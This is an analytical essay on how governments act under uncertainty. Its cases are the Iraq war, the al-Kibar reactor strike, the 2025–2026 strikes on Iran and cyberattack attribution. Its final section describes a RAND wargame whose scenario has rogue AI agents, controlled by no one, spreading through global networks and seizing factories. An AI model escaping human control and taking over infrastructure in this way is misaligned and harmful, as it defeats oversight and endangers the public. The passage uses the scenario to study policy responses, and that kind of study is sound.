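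Lake raises two objections that bear on whether doubt caused the war. First, he argues that nearly everyone in the administration was wrongly convinced that Iraq was developing prohibited weapons, so a theory about uncertainty does not describe them. Second, a preventive war makes sense only if it is effective and takes few lives and little money. The administration thought mainly about removing Saddam and gave little attention to governing Iraq afterwards. Nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the years that followed. Lake considers this neglect a failure of reasoning that the model cannot explain.

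Debs and Monteiro reply that American officials were not certain that Saddam was building weapons but could not rule it out. They concede that the administration demanded exceptionally strong proof that there were no weapons. But they don't think its misperceptions were necessary for the war, because many politicians outside the administration drew the same conclusion. The Senate authorised force by 77 votes to 23. As Lake observes, though, Debs and Monteiro developed their theory with Iraq in mind, so its good fit with Iraq does not test it.

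Other scholars doubt that the weapons were the main reason. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023), a review of the debate, describes a school that gives more weight to the goal of American primacy, which Cheney, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy Paul Wolfowitz had long believed in. If this is right, officials may have overstated the threat to win support for a war they wanted for other reasons.

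Robert Jervis thought that no responsible analyst could have concluded from the evidence available in 2002 that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. But he thought analysts should have been much less certain that the programmes continued, since they relied more on what seemed plausible for Saddam than on direct evidence. This defence of the analysts weakened in early 2003, as inspectors visited suspected sites and found nothing. The agencies wrote no new estimate of the programmes to take account of this.

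If doubt had been the Bush administration's main concern, it would have wanted the intelligence estimate before senators requested it, a new one after the inspectors reported, and probably a few more months of inspections. It sought none of these. It may have believed that nothing could settle the matter, but it seems to have acted more like a government that had already decided to go to war. Doubt is probably a better explanation for why so many others supported the war than for why Bush chose it.

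### The reactor at al-Kibar

The American case against Syria developed slowly. At the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials said Syria began cooperating with North Korean nuclear specialists in about 1997. By 2003 they thought the work was probably nuclear but did not know where it was taking place or what it involved. In 2005 they received reports of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite pictures and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates, at a place they called al-Kibar.

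Syria had disguised the building's outline with thin walls and a false roof, so it did not look like a reactor from above, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon below. In spring 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite pictures. The interior photographs showed a reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium for its bombs. By early August Syria had finished the pipes and pump house for the cooling water. As far as the Americans could tell, the reactor could then start at any time, though they thought weeks or months of testing were likely first.

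The officials had high confidence that this was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear work. Before the strike they had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor. They told Bush that it was meant to make material for nuclear weapons, but they had low confidence in that judgment.

The officials had judged by elimination that the building was part of a weapons programme. It had no power lines to carry electricity away and suited research less well than Syria's known facilities, and they could think of no other reason for Syria to take on such an expensive and risky project. But they had found no work on a bomb and no plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and they did not explain where Syria would get its uranium. When a reporter remarked that the project made no sense without an extraction plant, one official agreed.

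The officials insisted that "low confidence" referred to the amount of evidence, not to doubt about the conclusion. If a president thinks a weapons programme is 90% likely, the threshold for a strike is the same whether the evidence is thin or plentiful. But one new document could overturn a judgement based on thin evidence, so there is more reason to wait for more evidence before striking.

### Why Israel struck and the United States did not

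Bush wrote in his memoir, Arab News reported, that Israel bombed the site after failing to persuade his administration to do so. He wrote that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies told him it had a weapons programme. Cheney argued for an American strike but, by his own account, none of the other advisers in the room supported him. The administration preferred to combine diplomacy with a threat of force to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor before it began operating.

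Israel had much the same evidence about the building as the United States but far more to lose. It considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence, whereas the United States could have deterred a Syrian bomb from a safe distance. Israel also had to strike before the reactor was running, because a later air strike could spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. Diplomacy would have warned Syria that the reactor had been discovered and given it time to start it.

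Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. American officials said that Israel had neither asked for a "green light" nor received one. Both governments then said almost nothing, because, the Americans explained at the briefing, public confirmation would have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. Syria's secrecy had made the reactor hard to find, but it also lowered the risk of retaliation, since Syria could not easily demand revenge for the loss of a reactor it denied having.

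Israel could have recovered from a mistake more easily than the United States could in Iraq. If the building Israel bombed had been a missile facility, as Syria later claimed, Israel would have destroyed a military site and risked a war for no good reason. That would have been serious, but the United States could not limit the damage in the same way once it had overthrown Iraq's government.

### What the IAEA concluded

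The IAEA had learned about the building too late to inspect it. By October 2007, Syria had demolished what was left and covered the site with earth. When inspectors visited in June 2008, they found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli munitions, but the agency thought that improbable given the particles' shape and distribution. It also found that the original water pipes suited a reactor and had not been connected to the treatment plant that Syria said they supplied.

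In May 2011 the IAEA concluded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It could not assess three other sites that might have been connected. The IAEA regretted that nobody had shared the information with it in good time, and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. Yukiya Amano, its director, said that the case should have come to the agency. His view fits what happened in Iraq, where inspectors had been more accurate than the intelligence agencies. But Syria barely cooperated after the inspectors' first visit, and it could have stalled in the same way in 2007 until it had started the reactor.

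The evidence improved after Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government told the IAEA about an undeclared second site and let inspectors in during August 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reported that the inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. This partly answered a question about fuel that American officials could not resolve in 2008. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, called the reactor near-complete and able to produce material for nuclear weapons. But Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear configurat să producă arme* quoted him as saying that the agency could not judge intentions. The question on which the American agencies had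 low confidence was therefore still partly open nineteen years after the strike.

### What changed between 2003 and 2007

One of the officials at the briefing credited "lessons learned", presumably from Iraq. The agencies now distinguished more carefully between what they had evidence for and what they inferred. By that standard, much of the 2002 estimate would have received a lower confidence rating, since its writers were highly confident that Iraq had chemical stockpiles but had little specific information about them. The new process was weaker in allowing for dissent, because Bush restricted knowledge of the reactor to a small group led by the CIA. The officials said all the agencies contributed, but a smaller group has fewer potential dissenters, and the dissents were the most useful parts of the 2002 estimate.

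The evidence on Syria in 2007 was also better than the evidence on Iraq in 2003. A reactor is large enough to photograph, and Washington had photographs of the one in Syria. In Iraq, it had demanded proof that the country had no banned weapons, which no photograph could provide. It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from reform and how much from luck in getting the photographs.

American officials still treated concealment as a sign of guilt. After Syria buried the ruins, the White House (2008) said the cover-up had strengthened its belief that the reactor was not peaceful. This was a fair inference about Syria, but similar reasoning had badly misled analysts about Iraq. Governments also hide missile bases, old violations and weakness.

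Bush had other reasons for caution in 2007. He had well over 150,000 troops in Iraq, and a strike on Syria could have drawn them into a second war. Few foreign governments would have accepted another American claim about a secret weapons programme after the one about Iraq proved wrong. Even perfect intelligence might not have persuaded him to attack Syria. He was much keener to fight in 2003, and better intelligence might not have changed his mind then either.

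Bush could also decline to bomb the Syrian reactor because Israel was prepared to act, so he never had to choose between bombing it and letting it run. The episode is therefore weak evidence that doubt alone would have held the United States back.

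## Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, inspectors could estimate the amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium to within a few kilograms. The dispute was about what Iran meant to do with it, whereas in Iraq and Syria the main question had been what the government possessed. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month and began a second, longer war on 28 February 2026. By the end of that year inspectors could not say where the uranium was, so governments were unsure of Iran's capability as well as its intentions.

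### Close to a bomb, but without one

Iran was a threshold state, meaning it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but had not done so. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched up to 20% and more than eight tonnes enriched to 5% or less.

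The percentage is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Uranium enriched to 60% is already most of the way to weapons grade. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. Removing 988 of the others leaves twelve atoms, seven of them uranium-235, which is close to 60%. Removing four more brings the share to nearly 90%.

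The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, could be enough for a bomb. Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director, therefore said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that he cautioned this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

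Breakout time is the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium from a gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, build the explosives that set it off, and make the device fit a missile or aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) estimates that before June 2025 Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, but would probably have needed up to six months to build warheads. Iran may not even have needed weapons-grade uranium. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Axios in *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* that uranium enriched to 60% could still produce "a huge bang".

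A government that wanted to wait for proof could claim to have six months or only a week, depending on whether it counted the work that followed enrichment. Enrichment took place in known plants that inspectors visited, but Iran could do much of the later work in small workshops that nobody was watching. If Israel doubted it would find those workshops, its last reliable chance to act was at the end of the breakout period, when Iran would have enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

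### What Israel and the United States believed

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that public talk of building them had become less taboo in Iran.

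Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a different account on 13 June, as Israeli aircraft attacked Iran. He said that Iran had recently taken steps it had never taken before to turn its uranium into weapons, and could have a nuclear weapon within a year or even a few months. Israel did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check these claims.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because scientists can work on parts of a weapon before their leader decides to build one, and a leader may want that work done so that he can decide later. The governments differed more over how much safety the absence of a decision provided. American analysts expected to notice if Khamenei changed his mind. Israel, which is smaller and closer to Iran, had less reason to rely on noticing in time. President Donald Trump sided with Israel, saying of Gabbard's testimony, "I don't care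 what she said." Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. This described Iran's readiness and did not contradict what she had said about its intent.

Iran said its programme was peaceful, but Miles Pomper, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Axios that there was "not really a civilian use for 60%" enriched uranium. Iran might have wanted the uranium to make a bomb, to trade for an end to sanctions, or to warn that it could build a bomb if attacked. If Iran meant it as a warning, it did not prevent an attack, because Iran had not finished building an arsenal.

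The IAEA's findings gave reasons both to distrust Iran and to doubt that it had an organized weapons program. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection agreement by failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities. The board also found that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. But in March 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he still saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons".

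### How the strikes ended the inspections

On the same day as the board's vote, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel's attack began that morning. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped on the 24th. The agency had suspended its work when the attacks began, and it withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which restricted the inspectors' return.

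Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in August 2025, and by February 2026 they had visited every undamaged site except a power plant at an early stage of construction. (The Associated Press reported in November that they had inspected only Bushehr since June 2025, but the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) lists the other visits.) But Iran gave them no access to the sites that mattered most, its four declared enrichment plants, two of which are at Natanz and one each at Fordow and Isfahan. Inspectors had never seen the Isfahan plant and did not know exactly where it was.

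In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, including at the bombed sites. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the stockpile. The resolution therefore led Iran to end an agreement that might have provided some of that information, though the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had taken no steps to carry it out.

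On 27 February 2026, the day before the second war, the IAEA reported that it could not give the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The agency normally aims to check such material every month. Satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored much of the uranium. The vehicles might have been there to repair the tunnels, guard them or remove the uranium.

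Some of this doubt predated the strikes. Iran had barred inspectors from its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so nobody outside Iran knew how many machines it had made by the time of the attack. But the uncertainty about where the uranium was was new. Israel had destroyed Syria's reactor at al-Kibar before it could produce anything, whereas Iran's material already existed, in canisters about the size of a scuba tank.

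According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), Grossi judged in March 2026 that a little over 200 kg of the 60% uranium lay underground at Isfahan, enough for about five bombs. The senior American general had reportedly told Congress that the United States attacked the tunnel entrances because the store was too deep for its largest conventional bomb. American intelligence officials believed that Iran could still reach the material through a small opening, but were highly confident that they would see any attempt to move it. The rest of the 60% uranium might be at Natanz or Fordow, somewhere else, or destroyed. Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had told the IAEA that it would move its nuclear materials if attacked, and on 16 June it said it had taken such measures.

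### The reasons given for the second war

American and Iranian negotiators met three times in February 2026, with Oman mediating. At the last meeting, on 26 February, Iran reportedly offered to stop enriching uranium for some years, accept broad inspections and keep no stockpile of enriched uranium. It wanted to resume enrichment afterwards on a scale the United States would not accept. Oman's foreign minister said a deal was within reach, and technical talks were due the following week. Trump said on 27 February that he was unhappy with how Iran was negotiating. The United States and Israel attacked the next day and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes.

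Trump announced the war in a video, presenting it mainly as prevention. He said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that "could soon reach the American homeland". His officials had given reasons to doubt both claims. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, had told reporters that month that Iran was not enriching uranium, though he thought it was trying to gain the ability to do so. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that if Iran chose to build a force of intercontinental missiles, it might need until 2035.

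Before the attack, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was a week from having material for a bomb. That estimate was about right for early June 2025, but it depended on working centrifuges, and the two sites where Iran had been enriching uranium had probably been out of action since the bombing later that month.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran was building missiles and drones as a shield for nuclear blackmail. By this argument, the missiles would deter a later strike on the nuclear programme, so the United States had only a limited time to attack. Hegseth also suggested that Iran had been planning to strike first, which would make the American attack preemptive.

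On the day of the attack, an unnamed official told reporters that Iran's ambition to acquire nuclear weapons was "ultimately" the threat, but that "in the short term" the threat came from its conventional missiles. The Arms Control Association, which opposed the war, takes this as an admission that no nuclear threat was imminent. The official did not quite say so, but the remark is hard to read any other way.

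The targets fit the official's account better than Trump's. The first strikes hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone launch sites and airfields. Grossi said on 2 March that no nuclear site had been hit, though the IAEA soon saw damage to the entrances at Natanz. The killing of Khamenei is harder to explain as a way to protect troops from missiles, and suggests that at least one of the two governments had larger aims.

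### Rubio's argument

Rubio gave the most unusual reason. He said the United States had known that Israel was going to attack, and that this would "precipitate an attack against American forces". He said the Americans "would suffer higher casualties" if they did not hit Iran's forces first.

Rubio's argument is preemptive in form because it rests on an attack he thought was about to happen. But that attack would have been retaliation for Israeli action that had not yet taken place. Rubio did not need to claim that Iran was near a bomb or wanted war with the United States. Israel's fear of what Iran might do years later led Washington to expect an attack within days.

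Rubio's reasoning holds only if the United States could not stop Israel. Later events cast some doubt on that assumption. In late November 2026, when Netanyahu was reportedly seeking support for new strikes, Trump said that Israel should wait until it had a stable government. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says New Israeli Strikes on Iran 'Would Certainly Make Sense'*, Gadi Eisenkot, who was trying to form one, opposed acting unless the United States led the effort. The comparison with February is imperfect because Israel was between governments by November. But in February, Washington had an obvious reason to ask for a delay, since technical talks were only days away.

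Rubio also assumed that Iran would answer an Israeli attack by hitting Americans. In the June 2025 war, however, Iran fired at Israel but left American bases alone for the first nine days, and it attacked one in Qatar only after the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. Iranian leaders may have concluded that the United States would eventually join any Israeli war, which would have given them less reason to spare American bases in 2026. The United States had also gathered a large fleet in the region, which gave Iran more targets and more reason to expect an attack.

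A example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose American forces would suffer 100 casualties if Iran struck them first, and 60 if they struck first and Iran hit back with what it had left. If an Iranian attack is certain, striking first prevents 40 casualties. If the chance of an attack is below 60%, waiting is better. Now suppose Iran would certainly retaliate for an Israeli attack, but American pressure had a 50% chance of preventing that attack. Waiting would then lead to 50 casualties on average, 10 fewer than striking first. These figures include only American casualties in the first exchange, not those in the months of war that followed.

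If governments accepted Rubio's reasoning as a general rule, any state could draw its protector into a war by convincing the protector that an attack was coming anyway. Scholars of alliances call this danger entrapment. It is also possible that Washington wanted the war and used Rubio's account to present it as defence. But he was describing a real military problem, the advantage of striking first. Iran faced the same problem, and if it was preparing an attack, as Hegseth suggested, this may have been why.

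### From the ceasefire to December 2026

A ceasefire in April stopped most of the fighting but did not resolve the uranium issue. Iran Herald's *Trump Threatens To Attack Iran Again If Peace Deal Not Finalized* reported that on 9 June the United States carried out what it called self-defence strikes after Iran shot down an American helicopter in the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments then reached a memorandum of understanding. RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Could Start 'Dropping Bombs' If Iran Doesn't 'Behave'* reported that Trump threatened to resume military action if he was dissatisfied with how Iran implemented it. In July the ceasefire broke down, and the United States reimposed the naval blockade it had first imposed in April.

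The IAEA stopped work again in the second war, on 28 February, and afterwards inspected only Bushehr, in early June and mid-September. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant. The agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

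Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it could not discuss inspections while Trump kept threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It had made the same argument in February, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had replied that Iran was legally required to admit inspectors whether or not the threats were removed. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that the United States and three European powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador answered that they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

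Both complaints have some force. Iran has a legal duty to declare its material. But if a report giving inspectors the uranium's location leaked, an attacker could use it to choose targets. Iran raised this worry in a letter to the IAEA about confidentiality, after Washington offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union refused American photographic flights in 1955 on similar grounds. A state hiding a bomb programme would make the same argument, so Iran's refusal alone is weak evidence about its plans.

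The IAEA suggested gradual technical steps that might let inspectors return. Iran's deputy foreign minister said in mid-November that they could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Smaller attacks continued. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American aircraft hit a missile site on Qeshm Island on 17 November, again in what an American official called self-defence.

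On 26 November Trump said that in any new campaign the United States would "absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain", a deeply buried site near Natanz that the IAEA has never inspected. In the same remarks he said that "we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). Iran has described the site as a centrifuge assembly plant, but its possible future use was evidently enough to make it a target.

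As of 4 December, Qatar and Pakistan were still carrying proposals between the two governments. Trump said new Israeli strikes "would certainly make sense" once Israel had a government, but he had approved none and planned to decide his next steps in the new year. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country was ready for dialogue even though those who claimed to want it had attacked Iran three times. Inspectors had not yet returned to any of the bombed nuclear sites.

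### Did the strikes reduce the danger?

People who say the strikes removed a danger are mostly talking about what Iran can do, while those who say the strikes made things worse are mostly talking about what it may now want to do and what outsiders can no longer see. Both can be right, because the danger is the chance that Iran decides to build a bomb multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds before anyone stops it. As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a decision to build was 10% before the strikes and the chance of success was 50%, the danger was 5%. If the strikes cut the chance of success to 20%, they reduced the danger as long as the chance of a decision to build stayed below 25%. If they raised that chance to 30%, the danger rose to 6%.

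There is good evidence that s fell at first. The strikes badly damaged the plants at Natanz and Fordow and the known centrifuge factories. In March 2026 the Arms Control Association, a critic of the bombing, judged that Iran would need longer to build a weapon than it would have before June 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported that in October Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites.

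Most of the work of enriching Iran's missing uranium is already done. Iran would need only a small number of centrifuges to finish it, and these could fit in a building that nobody has noticed. Lyman thinks the attacks of June 2025 may have made the threat greater than it would be if the IAEA still had full access. American surveillance of Isfahan helps, but it cannot account for canisters that were moved before the surveillance began or were never there. It is also less dependable than an inspector who can open the canisters.

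Outsiders know much less about d. Iran had been negotiating before both wars, so its leaders have reason to think that an agreement would not protect them, while nobody has bombed North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. The 2025 American assessment depended on Khamenei not having authorised a nuclear weapons programme. He had publicly called nuclear weapons forbidden under Islam, but he is now dead. The Arms Control Association warns that a ground operation to seize the uranium, which Trump has suggested, would strengthen Iranian factions that want a bomb.

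This fear has some historical support. Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 turned a hesitant programme into a secret and much more determined one. Iran might respond differently. Its leaders have now been attacked twice while they had no bomb, but they have also seen how deeply Israeli and American intelligence had penetrated their government. They may conclude that a new programme would be discovered and bring a third war. In November 2026 Iran still promised to resume full inspections once conditions allowed, though such a promise is easy to make.

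No public evidence shows that Iran has decided to build a bomb since the strikes. That lack of evidence is less reassuring than it was in early 2025, when inspectors would probably have noticed a large diversion of uranium within weeks. The strikes probably delayed any Iranian bomb, perhaps by a good deal, but they also left Israel and the United States less able to tell how long the delay will be. A government in that position may strike again just because it cannot rule out that Iran is building a bomb.

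## Cyberattacks whose author is unknown

The victim of a cyberattack may have to decide how to respond without knowing who carried it out or whether a state was involved, whereas Israel and the United States had no doubt whose uranium they were bombing.

### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 the United States seemed about to attack Iraq, which had declared three sites off limits to weapons inspectors. About 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier were heading for the Gulf when someone began breaking into the American military's unclassified networks, in a case officials named Solar Sunrise. According to an FBI memorandum quoted by the National Security Archive (2023), at least eleven systems were compromised, and the targets included bases from Maryland to Okinawa. The intruders reached no classified files, but they did get into the logistics, administration and accounting systems the military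 needed to send forces abroad. An Iraqi officer trying to slow the American deployment might well have chosen the same targets.

Investigators also found that the intruders had used an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. Early in the search, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. After about a week, officials thought ordinary hackers were more likely. But Hamre said they "didn't know for sure because there was an overseas element" (Kozaryn 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). Investigators took three weeks to identify the culprits, two 16-year-olds in California and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them.

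The suspicion of Iraq was reasonable. Suppose Iraq is behind 10 of every 100 serious intrusions in a month like that one, and 60% of Iraqi intrusions pass through the Emirati provider, compared with 10% of everyone else's. Six Iraqi intrusions and nine others would then take that route, so finding it raises the chance that Iraq is responsible from 10% to 40%. But intruders can choose their route. If other hackers knew that this one would throw suspicion on Iraq, and used it for 30% of their intrusions, the chance would be only 18%. Most of the early clues in a cyberattack are easy to fake, which makes them much weaker evidence than clues that are hard to fake.

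Hamre had called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Officials were inclined to infer from their scale and timing that a state was behind them, but these turned out to be poor evidence of who was responsible. Officials kept investigating, though, and the suspicion weakened before anyone acted on it. Waiting also did fairly little harm, because the teenagers caused little lasting damage.

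### Why attribution takes time

An intruder usually works through a chain of other people's computers, which investigators must trace back one machine at a time. In a 1998 case, the chain ran through universities and private internet companies. To get a court order for records, the FBI had to show specific facts linking the records to a crime. Harvard handed over some records on 13 February, but eleven days later agents were still asking users to consent to a full copy of the university's computers. When the next machine is abroad, investigators need help from a foreign government, which may refuse or be responsible for the attack itself.

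Tracing a cyberattack to a machine does not show who was using it or who gave that person orders. Two teenagers hacking for fun would have left much the same traces as two teenagers paid by Iraq. Intelligence agencies can sometimes find out who gave the orders by intercepting messages or recruiting a spy, but they may not be able to publish the proof without losing the source. A government can therefore be sure who attacked it but fail to convince its allies.

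Slow attribution weakens deterrence by punishment, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little fear of retaliation. The victim can retaliate on weaker evidence, but it will then hit the wrong country more often. Deterrence by denial avoids this problem, since a well-defended network keeps out intruders whoever they are.

### Spying that looks like preparation for war

Even a government that knows who broke into its networks may not know why. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the American scholar Ben Buchanan applied the security dilemma to computer networks. A state that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's systems in wartime has to break in long beforehand, because finding a way in and learning how the systems work take time. A state that only wants warning of attacks also has reason to break in, to learn what its rival's hackers are planning. Both intrusions look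 much the same to the victim, and an intruder who can copy files can often delete them too. This is close to what Jervis called a doubly dangerous world.

The choice of target sometimes helps explain the purpose of an intrusion. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, kept lasting access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Spying is a weak explanation, because a water company holds few secrets worth stealing. But the targets cannot show whether Beijing has decided to use the access, or would be content for Washington to find it and become more cautious about defending Taiwan.

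In a game that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the House of Representatives played Washington in a confrontation over Taiwan set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations played Beijing. Its first attacks held up West Coast ports for roughly three to five days. CSIS argues that such a delay also takes up leaders' time, because they have to work out whether Beijing is signalling, preparing for war or beginning an attack. The agent's American designers chose the material it learned from, so the game is better evidence of what they fear than of what China would do.

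The public record so far shows no war that started the way Buchanan's dilemma suggests one could. Governments routinely spy on each other and expect it, so finding an intruder may not change their view of a rival very much. This expectation is less reassuring in a crisis, when the discovery would come alongside troop movements and the victim would have only days to interpret it.

### Defend forward

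In 2018 the United States adopted a policy that depends on getting into other people's networks early. The Defense Department's cyber strategy that year said American forces would "defend forward" to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity short of armed conflict. The policy allows Cyber Command, the military command for computer operations, to act before a hostile operation reaches an American network. In the best-known early case, around the time of the November 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 presidential election.

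The case for the policy begins with the failure of threats to deter cyberattacks. Chinese hackers had stolen commercial secrets and Russia had interfered in an election. Each intrusion was too small to justify war or another severe reprisal, and the damage was done by the time investigators had established who was responsible. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American scholars who developed the related idea of "persistent engagement", argued that the United States should contest such operations continuously instead of waiting to punish them. They expected rivals to learn from repeated contact what each side would tolerate.

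Buchanan's argument suggests why defending forward might go wrong. Russian officials who find Cyber Command in their networks cannot be sure that it came only to stop an attack, and may break into more American systems to protect themselves. Jason Healey of Columbia University warned in 2019 that the policy might provoke rivals into doing more instead of wearing them down. Hackers also often work through machines in neutral or allied countries, whose governments may object to American operations there. Officers must also identify an attack's source before they can act against it. In the first week of February 1998, an officer with orders to defend forward might have mistakenly gone after the provider in the Emirates.

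Both sides of this argument have trouble proving their case. If Russian interference falls after an American operation, Russia may have been deterred or may have had no plans to do more. If it rises, Russia may be retaliating or may have intended to do more anyway.

The Biden administration kept the policy in the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy. American teams also search other countries' networks for intruders when those countries invite them, which raises fewer of these objections. The rules for approving offensive operations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often the United States now acts under the policy or how good its evidence has to be.

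### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested how officials might react to a much worse attack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. RAND designed each session for ten to sixteen participants, who played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A RAND facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

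In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody tells the participants who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

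In the first turn, the response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, and a government that had mobilised first would have had to ask Beijing for help a week later.

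Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Some invented numbers show when it pays to limit the response to such measures:

| Response | Harm if China did it | Harm if a rogue AI did it |
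|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Seek China's help | 60 | 10 |
| Take only neutral measures | 30 | 30 |

With these figures, the government does best to confront China only if the probability that China is guilty is above 87.5%, and to ask for its help only if that probability is below 40%. In between, it does best to take the neutral measures and keep investigating. Without neutral measures, it would confront China at any probability above 69%. Preparing neutral measures in advance therefore raises the level of proof a sensible government would require before confronting anyone.

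Doubt about whether more attacks were coming had the opposite effect. Participants said it would make them lean towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action caused disruption too. A second attack would make waiting more harmful, so this is another case of the closing window. Participants could come under pressure to act before they knew who was responsible.

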